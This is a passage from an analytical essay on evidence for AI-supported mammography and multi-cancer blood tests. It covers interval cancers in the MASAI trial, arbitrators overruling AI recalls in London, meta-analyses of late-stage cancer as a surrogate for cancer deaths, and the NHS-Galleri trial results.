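By the biopsy standard, AI support was clearly better. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, an increase of 29%. The number of false alarms hardly changed (772 with AI and 765 without), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

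In January 2026 Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported what happened over the next two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, which works out at 82 and 93 cancers. Adding them to the cancers found at screening gives the following totals:

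| | AI group: screening | AI group: interval | AI group: total | Control: screening | Control: interval | Control: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 338 | 82 | 420 | 262 | 93 | 355 |
| Invasive | 270 | 75 | 345 | 217 | 89 | 306 |
| In situ | 68 | 7 | 75 | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| Larger than 20 mm | 44 | 38 | 82 | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| Non-luminal A | 98 | 43 | 141 | 77 | 59 | 136 |

(Non-luminal A cancers are invasive cancers outside the luminal A subtype, which has the best prognosis.)

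The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading by two radiologists, allowing for up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its goal. This result is useful because the method saves radiologists so much time.

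But the trial did not show a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 per 1,000, with an interval of −0.28 to 0.70. In a group of 53,000 women, the data are compatible with a range from about 37 fewer interval cancers to 15 more.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treats the 12% fall as an established improvement. But Gommers and her colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say that the study "was not powered to show superiority", though they think the results suggest a benefit. The falls in invasive, large and non-luminal A interval cancers are encouraging but rest on small numbers. Even for the biggest fall, 43 cancers against 59, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08.

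The trial did find a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. This adds little separate confirmation, because most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The 76 extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to that level even if none of them would ever have harmed anyone.

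### Where are the other 65?

Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared there afterwards, so after two years that group had 65 more diagnoses. If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group would have had only about 17 interval cancers.

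Earlier detection could explain much of the gap. Most women in the trial have a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms in that time. Radiologists would have found such a tumour at the next round anyway. The subtypes fit this explanation quite well. The AI group had 21 more non-luminal A cancers at screening and 16 fewer in the interval, so the two groups' totals nearly match. Almost all the surplus consists of in situ cancers (26) and other invasive cancers, mostly luminal A (34).

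Unfortunately, overdiagnosis would produce the same pattern, and it is too early to rule it out. Hernström and colleagues point out that low-grade DCIS did not increase (three cases in each group) and that 12 of the 21 extra DCIS cases were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also takes the extra cancers, most of them small, invasive and clear of the lymph nodes, as a sign of real benefit, not overdiagnosis. But a small tumour that has not reached the lymph nodes could be either a dangerous one caught early or a harmless one. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade 1, the least aggressive grade.

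Chance probably contributed too. It is unlikely to explain the whole surplus of 65 (rough 95% interval: 10 to 120), but the 29% increase may be somewhat too high. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three prospective trials, including MASAI, and finds an increase of 13% (interval: −17% to 55%).

The gap between the groups also widened late in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that detection among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The final totals imply rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 among the remaining 26,000 or so. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI, which could explain the rise in the AI group but not the fall in the control group.

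The next screening round should help distinguish between these explanations, because the surplus should shrink if AI support led to earlier diagnoses. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study that round (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). The comparison will be fair only if radiologists read both groups' later mammograms in the same way.

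### How far better reading can lower the rate

Better reading could not have prevented most of the 93 interval cancers in the control group, so a fall of 11 is more substantial than it looks next to 76 extra detections. Some tumours are invisible on the mammogram, and others grow only after it. To estimate how many were missed, radiologists re-examine the earlier images once they know about the cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists did this for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* gives 13% for a British cohort and about 20% for the British programme as a whole.

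If these shares apply to the 93 Swedish cancers, perfect readers would have caught about 12 to 29 of them. A reduction of 11 would then be a large part of what was achievable. This limit is only approximate, since programmes differ and an AI may respond to signs that radiologists cannot see even in hindsight.

Interval cancers are therefore hard to use as an outcome, because most of them would occur however good the readers were, which dilutes any difference between good and bad reading. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall from the Swedish rate. Britain has begun recruiting for EDITH, a trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Interval cancers are more common in Britain because women wait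 three years between mammograms. If EDITH compares two equal groups, it might be barely large enough to detect a fall of that size, but its last interval cancers will not appear until the 2030s.

The interval cancer rate can fall much further when women also have an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a Swedish randomized trial in which AI picked out 1,315 women who had clear mammograms but a high estimated risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 than those who did not. Because the women were selected for high risk, an ordinary programme could not be expected to achieve the same reduction. Still, the result suggests that the limit on detection is often the mammogram itself rather than the person or software reading it.

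### Arbitration in two London centres

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) directly studied how well radiologists judged the AI's individual warnings, which MASAI's totals do not show. It used Google's mammography software and old records from two London screening centres. In Britain, two readers look at each mammogram. One centre sends a case to arbitration when the readers disagree, and the other whenever either reader wants a recall.

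The researchers selected 50,000 women, most of whom had been screened in 2016, and excluded about 4,400, nearly all because the AI could not process their images. They knew who had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 had cancer. The original readers had found 352 of these cancers at the visit, 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next round.

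Warren and colleagues compared the two original readers with a pair made up of the original first reader and the AI. The two arrangements together produced 8,732 cases for arbitration. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, decided all of them without knowing the outcomes. They saw any earlier mammograms the woman had, the opinions of the human readers and, where the AI was the second reader, the boxes it had drawn around suspicious areas. Their decisions did not affect any patient's care.

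The table shows how many women with cancer would have been recalled under each arrangement, calculated from the study's percentages. "Before arbitration" means at least one of the two readers recommended recall.

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the visit | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
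| Before the next round | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the pair with the AI picked up 73 more of the later cancers than the two human readers did. After arbitration, it picked up 10 more. The final results were non-inferior to those of two human readers, and using the AI halved the number of initial readings but required 53% more arbitrations. It did not lead to earlier detection, which was the main hope for the AI.

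### What follow-up does to the arbitrators' record

The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall 2,400 times. How good those decisions look depends on when one stops counting:

| Cancers counted | Women with cancer | Women without a known cancer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the visit | 13 | 2,387 | 184 to 1 |
| Plus interval cancers | 41 | 2,359 | 58 to 1 |
| Plus next-round cancers | 93 | 2,307 | 25 to 1 |

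An evaluator with only the results from the visit would conclude that the arbitrators were right 99.5% of the time. After 39 months, the figure is 96%, and the number of known mistakes has risen sevenfold.

More worryingly, the arbitrators seem to have been unable to tell which of the AI's other recalls were worth keeping. The AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers (about 37 women) and 29% of the next-round cancers (about 68 women). The arbitrators overruled 28 and 52 of these recalls, roughly three-quarters in each case. They overruled a similar share of recalls among women who stayed free of cancer (2,307 of 3,124, or 74%).

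Results from the visit are also biased towards the human readers. A cancer counts as found at the visit only if the original process led to a recall and a diagnosis, so the two humans score 352 out of 352. The AI can match but not beat them on these cancers. Follow-up adds the cancers that the original process missed, where the AI could do better.

Not all 93 overruled cancers were lost opportunities, though. Specialists had marked the tumour's position for 84 of the women. In 48 of them, the AI had drawn a box around at least one cancer, but in the other 36 its boxes were all in the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to dismiss them. Misplaced marks are also common in 3D mammography. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, an AI marked the true site in 16 and a wrong one in 11.

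Even after a recall for the right spot, further tests might have found nothing, and some of the cancers found in the next round would have been just as treatable three years later. A study of old images cannot show what further tests would have found or which cancers would have been easier to treat if found earlier.

The arbitrators also had good reason to overrule most of the AI's recalls. Recalling all 2,400 women would have found at most 93 cancers, about one for every 26 women. Of the women this arrangement did recall after arbitration, one in five had cancer or developed it during follow-up. But the arbitrators could not identify which of the AI's recalls they should have upheld.

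### Why they overruled correct recalls

Earlier mammograms may be part of the explanation. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all cases sent to arbitration with the AI as second reader. The arbitrators may have seen no change since the previous mammogram and concluded there was nothing to find. They also knew that the AI did not look at earlier images, which gave them another reason to trust their own comparison.

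The AI's presentation did not help either. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 misplaced boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, so a correct box often appeared alongside a wrong one. The software showed no scores to indicate which box it rated as more suspicious. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and after the study 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

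Estimates of an AI's effect can be badly wrong if they leave out arbitration. The companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used records from five British services to simulate replacing the second reader with the same software. It calculated that detection would rise by at least 17.7%, but it looked only at the readings before arbitration. In the London study, where people made the final decision, detection went from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

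Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators might learn when to trust the AI if they received feedback on its predictions and the outcomes. That feedback would have to wait for the next screening round. If it came from biopsies at the visit, the arbitrators' decisions would count as correct for 80 of the 93 cancers for which they overruled the AI, and they would learn to keep dismissing such cancers.

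## Tumour size and stage at detection as stand-ins for cancer death

Interval cancers show which tumours screening missed, but not how many people die as a result. To gauge this without waiting for deaths, researchers look at how large a cancer is and how far it has spread when doctors find it. Almost all the evidence on how well these measures stand in for deaths comes from screening trials without AI.

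Pathologists measure the tumour's diameter and check the nearby lymph nodes, small glands that filter fluid from the surrounding tissue and are often the first place a cancer spreads. Doctors combine these findings with scans to assign a stage. The definitions vary between cancers, but generally a stage I tumour is small and confined to the organ where it began, and a stage II tumour is larger or has reached a few nearby nodes. A stage III cancer has spread more widely through nearby tissue or nodes, and a stage IV cancer has reached distant parts of the body.

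These features predict a lot about an individual patient. About 90% of women whose ovarian cancer is found early live for at least five years, compared with about 30% of those whose cancer is found late, according to Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*. For breast cancer, doctors can combine size, nodes and grade in the Nottingham prognostic index, which Moss, Waller and colleagues (2005), in *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40*, used to forecast deaths:

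index = 0.2 × size in centimetres + grade (1 to 3) + node score (1 to 3)

The node score is 1 if no nodes contain cancer, 2 if one to three do, and 3 if four or more do. A woman with a 15 mm, grade 2 tumour and clear nodes scores 0.3 + 2 + 1 = 3.3, and 90% of women in her group survive ten years. A woman with a 30 mm, grade 3 tumour and two affected nodes scores 5.6, and 47% of her group survive that long.

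Moving a woman from the second group to the first does not necessarily raise her chance of survival from 47% to 90%, because, as with a cancer confirmed by biopsy, she may only be learning of the same disease sooner. Detection at an earlier stage prevents no death if treatment would fail at both stages or succeed at both, according to *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024), a briefing from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC).

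The number of deaths prevented by detecting cancers earlier depends on how much the risk of death differs between stages. Suppose 100 people would have had a late-stage cancer, and screening catches 20 of them early. If 70% of late-stage patients and 10% of early-stage patients die, and the 20 take on the early-stage risk, screening prevents 20 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 12 deaths. If the two risks are 95% and 90%, it prevents one. Owens, Gulati and Etzioni (2022), in *Stage Shift as an Endpoint in Cancer Screening Trials*, worked out a formula of this kind and compared its predictions with the results of published trials. The predictions were not consistently accurate. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, report that the formula was almost exactly right for a large European trial of prostate screening, but predicted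 a 10% fall in deaths for the American National Lung Screening Trial, which found a 20% fall.

Stage can also understate a benefit, as the lung result illustrates. Surgeons may cure small stage III tumours more often than large ones, and patients whose tumours are found at 8 mm may do better than those whose tumours are found at 18 mm, although both are stage I. Finding tumours at a smaller size within the same stage does not change the number of late-stage cancers.

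### Two forecasts and the deaths that followed

Two British breast screening trials forecast deaths from the tumours they found and later counted the deaths. The UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial, which ran from 1989 to 1996, randomly assigned 99,389 women aged 50 to 62 to a mammogram every year or the usual one after three years. Its planners meant to judge it by predicted deaths, because they estimated that this would require 2.74 times fewer women than counting real ones. These figures come from van Ravesteyn, Heijnsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Prediction of higher mortality reduction for the UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial*, and cover women who had attended an earlier screen and been clear of cancer:

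| | One screen after three years | Screening every year |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 38,492 | 37,530 |
| Cancers found, including DCIS | 248 | 287 |
| Invasive, up to 20 mm | 134 | 170 |
| Invasive, larger than 20 mm | 69 | 63 |
| Later deaths from these cancers | 55 | 50 |

Tumours in the annual group were significantly smaller. Of the invasive tumours with a known size, 73% were no larger than 20 mm, compared with 66% in the other group. The forecast based on size, nodes and grade was for somewhat fewer deaths, but the difference was not statistically significant. After a median of 13.5 years, the ratio of breast cancer deaths was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.37).

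So the deaths neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast. The planners had expected 25% fewer deaths with annual screening. When van Ravesteyn and colleagues simulated the trial, they found a 17% reduction, and calculated that detecting it would have required about 945,000 women using actual deaths or 345,000 using predicted deaths. The surrogate reduced the number of women needed, but the trial was still far too small.

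The table also shows why the share of small tumours can mislead. Annual screening found 36 more small invasive tumours but only six fewer large ones. The rate of large tumours per woman fell by 6%, close to the 7% fall in deaths. With so few deaths, the match could easily be due to chance, but a 6% fall is much smaller than a reader would expect from hearing that the average tumour was "significantly smaller".

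The UK Age trial gave a clearer result. It randomly assigned 160,921 women aged 40 or 41, a third to annual mammograms until about age 48 and the rest to usual care. Moss and colleagues forecast deaths from the 1,287 cancers diagnosed by the end of 1999. Screening had found some cancers of a kind that were still undetected in the control group, so the researchers could not simply apply survival rates to each group's tumours. Instead, they discounted each cancer found by screening by the chance that it would still have been undetected without screening, and counted survival from the date a woman joined the trial rather than the date of her diagnosis. With each of three prognostic indices, the predicted ratio of deaths at ten years was 0.89 or 0.90.

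The actual ratio at ten years was 0.75 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.97), based on 83 deaths in the screened group and 219 in the control group, which was twice as large. The forecast was in the right direction but predicted less than half the actual effect. Moss and colleagues had warned that it might underestimate the effect, as a similar forecast had for women in their forties in a Swedish trial. After the tenth year, death rates in the two groups hardly differed. The cumulative ratio over about 23 years was 0.88, which is close to the forecast, but this doesn't show that the forecast was accurate, because it was for ten years.

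### Counting late cancers or their share

A screening programme can lower the share of cancers that are late-stage either by preventing late-stage cancers or by detecting additional early-stage ones. Telling these apart requires counting the late-stage cancers among everyone invited to screening.

Screening can lower the share of cancers found late without much changing their number. The Mayo Lung Project was an American trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests in the 1970s. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of lung cancers found late in that trial was 24% lower with screening. However, the number of late-stage cancers per person was only 2% lower, and lung cancer deaths were 6% higher, a difference that chance could explain. In CAP, a British trial that invited men to a prostate blood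 test, the share of cancers with an aggressive appearance was 37% lower, but their number was unchanged. Prostate cancer deaths were 4% lower, which chance could also explain.

These two trials are typical. Across 55 trials, screening's effect on the share of cancers found at a late stage had a correlation of 0.30 with its effect on deaths, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.54. The correlation was 0.69 for the number of late-stage cancers. Rebolj and colleagues advise against using the share at all. The German PRAIM study's mix of stages and grades, which covers only cancers found at screening, is therefore weak evidence of whether AI support reduced late-stage disease. The claim that a tool finds "a higher proportion of early cancers" has the same weakness.

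### Three meta-analyses, two conclusions

The number of late-stage cancers is a more plausible stand-in for cancer death. In 2024 and 2025, three teams tested it by trial-level association, comparing each trial's effect on late-stage cancer with its effect on deaths. The teams used many of the same trials but disagreed about what the results meant.

The first analysis, from IARC, covered 41 trials. Its senior author, Hilary Robbins, presented the results at a conference and asked whether a fall in late-stage cancer in a trial of a multi-cancer test would indicate a fall in deaths. "Unfortunately, the answer is, 'Probably not,'" Robbins said, as quoted in The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* (2024). Soon afterwards, Dai, Georg Luebeck and colleagues (2024) analysed 33 trials in *Strong association between reduction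 of late-stage cancers and reduction of cancer-specific mortality* and reported close associations for every major cancer they examined. Rebolj and colleagues then analysed 57 trials and reached a conclusion between the two.

| Correlation (95% interval) | IARC | Dai and colleagues | Rebolj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.92 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.89 | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Breast | 0.70 (−0.26 to 0.96) | 0.97 | 0.79 (0.49 to 0.94) |
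| Bowel | 0.39 (−0.27 to 0.80) | 0.87 | 0.58 (0.27 to 0.93) |
| Prostate | −0.69 (−0.99 to 0.81) | 0.99 | about 0.4 |

(The second column gives the square roots of the published R² values, which is a rough conversion. The last prostate figure is a calculation from the five prostate trials in the review's data.)

The estimates agree for lung cancer. For other cancers they differ, but the intervals are wide enough that the differences may not be real. IARC's interval for breast cancer runs from a weak negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one, and its interval for prostate cancer covers almost every possible value. With six breast trials and four prostate trials, IARC's data can't establish whether late-stage cancer is a good or bad surrogate in these diseases.

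The estimates differ because of several choices, of which the definition of "late" is probably the most important for breast cancer. IARC tried to use stages III and IV for every cancer. But few women in the mammography trials had a cancer at stage III or beyond, and those who did were more often women who had skipped their screening appointment. Much of the benefit probably came from preventing stage II cancers, which IARC did not count as late. Rebolj and colleagues counted stage II, or any cancer in the lymph nodes, as late in most breast trials. They say they might have reached IARC's conclusion if they had used stage III and above.

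The teams also included different trials. For breast cancer, IARC had six, Dai and colleagues had five, and the 2025 review had 13, some of them trials of examination by hand. In one of the 13, a Canadian trial of mammography in women in their forties, those offered mammograms had 55% more cancers that had reached the lymph nodes and 36% more deaths from breast cancer. Both outcomes moved in the same direction, which supports the surrogate, though the excess of deaths could be due to chance.

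The correlation also depends on when deaths are counted. Dai and colleagues used the latest death counts available, while IARC used earlier ones. IARC's secondary analysis, which used later counts, agreed better with Dai's results. In the prostate part of PLCO, a large American trial, late-stage cancers fell by 15%, but deaths first appeared to rise by 9%. With longer follow-up, the change in deaths fell within the range predicted from the late-stage result. When a correlation is based on four trials, one trial like this can reverse its sign.

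Finally, the teams differed in how they treated small trials, which are noisy. Dai and colleagues and Rebolj and colleagues gave more weight to trials with more precise death counts. In the 2025 review's prostate data, the correlation is about 0.4 with those weights and about 0.2 without them, because without weights a Dutch pilot with 1,134 men counts as much as a British trial with 415,537.

Commercial interests may have affected how each side interpreted its numbers. The favourable analysis had seven authors, five of whom worked for GRAIL, a Californian company whose blood test was then in a trial that used late-stage cancer as its outcome. Peter Bach, who wrote the editorial praising IARC's sceptical analysis, was chief medical officer of DELFI Diagnostics, another company in the field. The 2025 review isn't neutral either, since one of its authors, Stephen Duffy, had co-written the GRAIL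 analysis and another, Peter Sasieni, helped lead the trial of GRAIL's test.

### How often the surrogate gave the wrong answer

Bach's editorial argues against using late-stage cancer as a stand-in for cancer death because it can lead to wrong conclusions about whether screening works. Of the 13 trials in which screening significantly reduced late-stage cancer, eight (62%) found no significant reduction in deaths. Of the nine trials in which screening significantly reduced deaths, four (44%) found no significant reduction in late-stage cancer.

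These figures exaggerate the problem, because a trial with too few deaths to establish an effect has not shown that there is none. Bach compares the first figure to the false-positive rate that trials normally hold to 5%, but that comparison would make sense only if the death counts were reliable enough to be treated as the true result.

Rebolj and colleagues asked instead whether the estimated effect on deaths fell inside the confidence interval for the effect on late-stage cancer. It did in 56 of 61 comparisons, and in 16 of the 19 where late-stage cancer clearly fell. This test errs in the other direction, because a small trial's interval is so wide that nearly any result will fit. In their data, when late-stage cancer clearly fell, deaths were almost always lower too, though in about half of those comparisons the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

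The exceptions are PLCO's prostate trial and a liver cancer trial in Qidong, China. The Qidong trial, the clearest failure in the data, gave 5,581 people at high risk blood tests that included a tumour marker. The more heavily screened group had 46% fewer late-stage liver cancers but no fewer deaths (a ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.29). Fewer than 10% of patients in either group lived two years after diagnosis, so finding the cancer at an earlier stage could do little to prevent deaths. Anyone who knew those survival rates could have predicted the result. Leaving out this trial raises the overall correlation from 0.69 to 0.78.

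One of the 57 trials comes close to the subject of automated decisions and human review. Between 1999 and 2003, a Finnish trial with 520,312 women compared ordinary reading of cervical smears with Papnet, a system in which a neural network picked out the most suspicious cells for a person to examine. Invasive cervical cancer was equally common in both groups, and the ratio of deaths was 1.11, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.92. The surrogate and the deaths agree, but the trial is weak evidence that the surrogate can predict deaths, because it found no clear difference between the groups in either.

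### What a slope of 0.28 means

A correlation describes how closely the trials follow a line. The line's slope indicates how large a fall in deaths to expect from a given fall in late-stage cancer. IARC's slope for breast cancer was 0.28. Going by that slope alone, a 20% fall in stage III and IV breast cancer predicts a fall in deaths of

0.28 × 20% = 5.6%.

If 1,000 women would have died without the programme, about 944 would die with it. The figure would be 800 if deaths fell in proportion to late-stage cancer. The same 20% fall in late-stage cancer predicts 15% fewer deaths for lung cancer (slope 0.75) and 8% fewer for bowel cancer (0.40). For prostate cancer the slope was −3.58, which would mean 72% more deaths. That result is not credible, which is a good reason not to trust slopes estimated from four trials.

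The breast slope is also uncertain, because 5.6% is the middle of a wide range and IARC's data are compatible with no relationship at all. The slope also depends on which cancers count as late. Webb and colleagues cite a county-level analysis of mammography that counted a cancer as advanced if it was larger than 20 mm or had spread to at least four lymph nodes. In that analysis, advanced cancers fell by 24% and deaths by 41%, so the percentage fall in deaths was about 1.7 times the fall in advanced cancers.

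This uncertainty makes a large difference to any forecast of deaths from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported reading. By the end of two years, 82 women in the AI group and 96 in the control group had a cancer larger than 20 mm, a fall of about 15%. Applying IARC's slope to that fall gives a forecast of 4% fewer deaths, while applying the county ratio gives about 25% fewer. Neither is based on quite the same definition of late cancer as the one used here. The 15% is also uncertain. A rough interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.64 to 1.15, so AI-supported reading may not have reduced the number of large cancers.

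### A correlation that chance can create

All three meta-analyses also use the same patients on both sides of the comparison. Long and colleagues show that this can make a useless surrogate look good.

Across trials of a screening test, late-stage cancer and cancer deaths can rise and fall together even if the test does nothing. If the screened group in one trial happens to include fewer people with late-stage cancer, it will probably also have fewer deaths, because late-stage cancer kills more often. In another trial, the screened group may by chance have more of both. A dozen such trials plotted on a graph will form a rising line. Long and colleagues prove that this happens whenever late-stage patients are more likely to die than early-stage ones, which is always the case in practice.

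The error can be large. In simulated sets of ten trials, with 20,000 people in each group and no effect of screening on late-stage cancer or cancer death, the association between the two outcomes was significant on a standard test in 94% of the sets, and the average slope was 0.93. When screening was simulated to reduce late-stage cancer by 12.5% but prevent no deaths, the test result still supported using late-stage cancer as a surrogate 86% of the time. Giving more weight to larger trials does not help, because the error arises within each trial.

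These cases are extreme because every simulated trial in a set had the same true effect. When the true effects varied but were unrelated to one another, the test was wrong 17% of the time with 20,000 people per group and 7% with 100,000, against an intended 5%. Chance contributes less when trials are larger and their true effects differ more.

There is good reason to distrust IARC's correlation of 0.99 for ovarian cancer. It rests on four comparisons, two of which are different arms of one British trial. For two of the four, Long and colleagues find that the data are compatible with no effect on either late-stage cancer or deaths, and a third is compatible with no effect on deaths. The fourth had only 27 deaths. The evidence for lung cancer is stronger. CT scans reduced late-stage cancer by 21% and deaths by 16% in one trial of more than 53,000 people, and by 29% and 24% in a Dutch and Belgian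 trial. Chest X-rays reduced late-stage cancer by 6% and deaths by 1% in nearly 155,000 people. Differences that large between big trials are unlikely to be due to chance.

Only 14 of the 57 trials reported late-stage cancer after screening had ended but before the main count of deaths, which is when a surrogate would be useful. Most of the others measured both at about the same time, so they are better evidence that the two are correlated than that late-stage cancer predicts deaths. In the 15 comparisons from the 14 trials with earlier stage data, the correlation was 0.74, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.90.

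### Why NHS-Galleri counted stages

NHS-Galleri, a randomized trial that England's National Health Service began in 2021, is the largest test so far of late-stage cancer as a substitute for deaths. It evaluates GRAIL's blood test, Galleri. Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and these carry chemical tags, called methylation, in patterns that differ from those of healthy cells. Galleri measures methylation in more than 100,000 regions of DNA, and a machine-learned algorithm decides whether the pattern suggests cancer and where in the body it probably started. The trial judged this automated decision by cancer stage, but did not test human review of the algorithm.

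NHS-Galleri had more than 142,000 participants, aged 50 to 77, from eight regions of England. Reports of the results differ on the exact number, but not by enough to affect any conclusion. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives 142,250, and The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 142,942.

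Every participant gave three blood samples, about a year apart. In one group, the laboratory ran the test and doctors investigated people with a positive result. In the other group, the laboratory stored the blood. Only people with a positive result learned which group they were in. The remaining participants did not know their group, and neither did the researchers, which was a first for a cancer screening trial.

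*The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* (Sasieni, Swanton and Neal, 2025) sets out the trial leaders' reasons for their choice of outcome. Several earlier screening trials took at least fifteen years to publish their effect on deaths, and by then both the tests and the treatments had changed. A trial designed around deaths would have needed 50% more participants and another three to four years. Modelling suggested that any lives the test saved would be saved mainly by catching cancers before stage III. The leaders also relied on the meta-analyses, arguing that few trials departed from the general trend, although the meta-analysts disagreed on interpretation. They add that if a test of this kind works, introducing it two years late could mean 28,000 more cancer deaths in the United Kingdom.

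Critics mostly made their case before the results. Robbins argued that results for a multi-cancer test combine cancers with very different links between stage and survival, many of which no screening trial has ever studied, so the same total fall in late-stage cancer could mean many lives saved or few, depending on which cancers it came from. "We care about cancer mortality; we need to simply measure it," Robbins told The Cancer Letter.

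Another objection is that aggressive tumours shed more DNA, so this kind of test may select cancers that will kill even when caught at stage I or II. Sasieni and colleagues accept that cancers Galleri can detect have a worse outlook than those it can't detect at the same stage. They reply that patients with detectable cancers still survive about as well as American cancer patients in general at the same stage. This is somewhat reassuring, but the data come from people who already had symptoms.

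The National Cancer Institute in the United States chose to measure deaths instead, starting with a pilot study of up to 24,000 people. Tests could be obsolete by the time a long trial ends, but Lori Minasian, who helps run cancer prevention at the institute, says most of the changes are in the software. If researchers keep the original laboratory measurements, they can later run a newer algorithm on them and see which cancers it would have found. This only partly addresses the problem, because it doesn't show what doctors would have done about those cancers or whether the patients would have lived longer.

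### Fewer stage IV cancers, more stage III

The NHS-Galleri trial missed its main goal. LabMedica reports that after three rounds, the rate of stage III and IV cancer in the tested group was 1.03 times that in the control group (interval 0.92 to 1.14). This figure covers 12 types of cancer chosen in advance, which NHS-Galleri says tend to grow quickly and are often found late. Its statement also reports no difference in late-stage cancer overall.

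*Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* (Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues, 2025), an independent forecast made before the results, estimated that late-stage cancer might fall by 6% to 23% over three years. The trial's interval rules out a fall of more than 8%, so only the 6% to 8% part of the forecast range is consistent with the results.

Stage IV cancer did fall in the same 12 types. It was 9% less common in the first round, 22% in the second and 26% in the third, and 14% less common overall (a ratio of 0.86, with an interval from 0.744 to 0.998). The researchers had planned this as a secondary comparison. Because the trial missed its main goal and this result only just reached significance, it is only suggestive.

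If stage IV cancers fell but the combined total for stages III and IV did not, stage III cancers must have risen. Suppose the control group had 100 cancers at each of these two stages. The tested group would then have had 86 at stage IV and about 206 in total, which leaves 120 at stage III, a rise of 20%. The actual mix may differ, but catching stage IV cancers at stage III cannot explain the results by itself, because it would have added only 14 cancers to stage III and left the total unchanged. The test must also have found cancers that had not yet been diagnosed in the control group, or chance must have contributed to the rest of the stage III increase and the 16% rise in stage I and II cancers. If the test also moved some cancers from stage III to stages I and II, there are even more stage III cancers to explain.

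Harpal Kumar of GRAIL says both that some cancers were found at stage III instead of stage IV, and that many stage III cancers were already present when the trial began, so testing found them at once while similar cancers in the control group went undetected. He expects those control-group cancers to appear with longer follow-up. The timing gives this some support, since the extra stage III cancers were concentrated in the first round, and the University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* mentions a trend towards fewer late-stage cancers in the second and third. Before the results, Sasieni and colleagues had also pointed out that the National Lung Screening Trial, in which screening did reduce deaths, found no fall in stage IV cancer in its first round.

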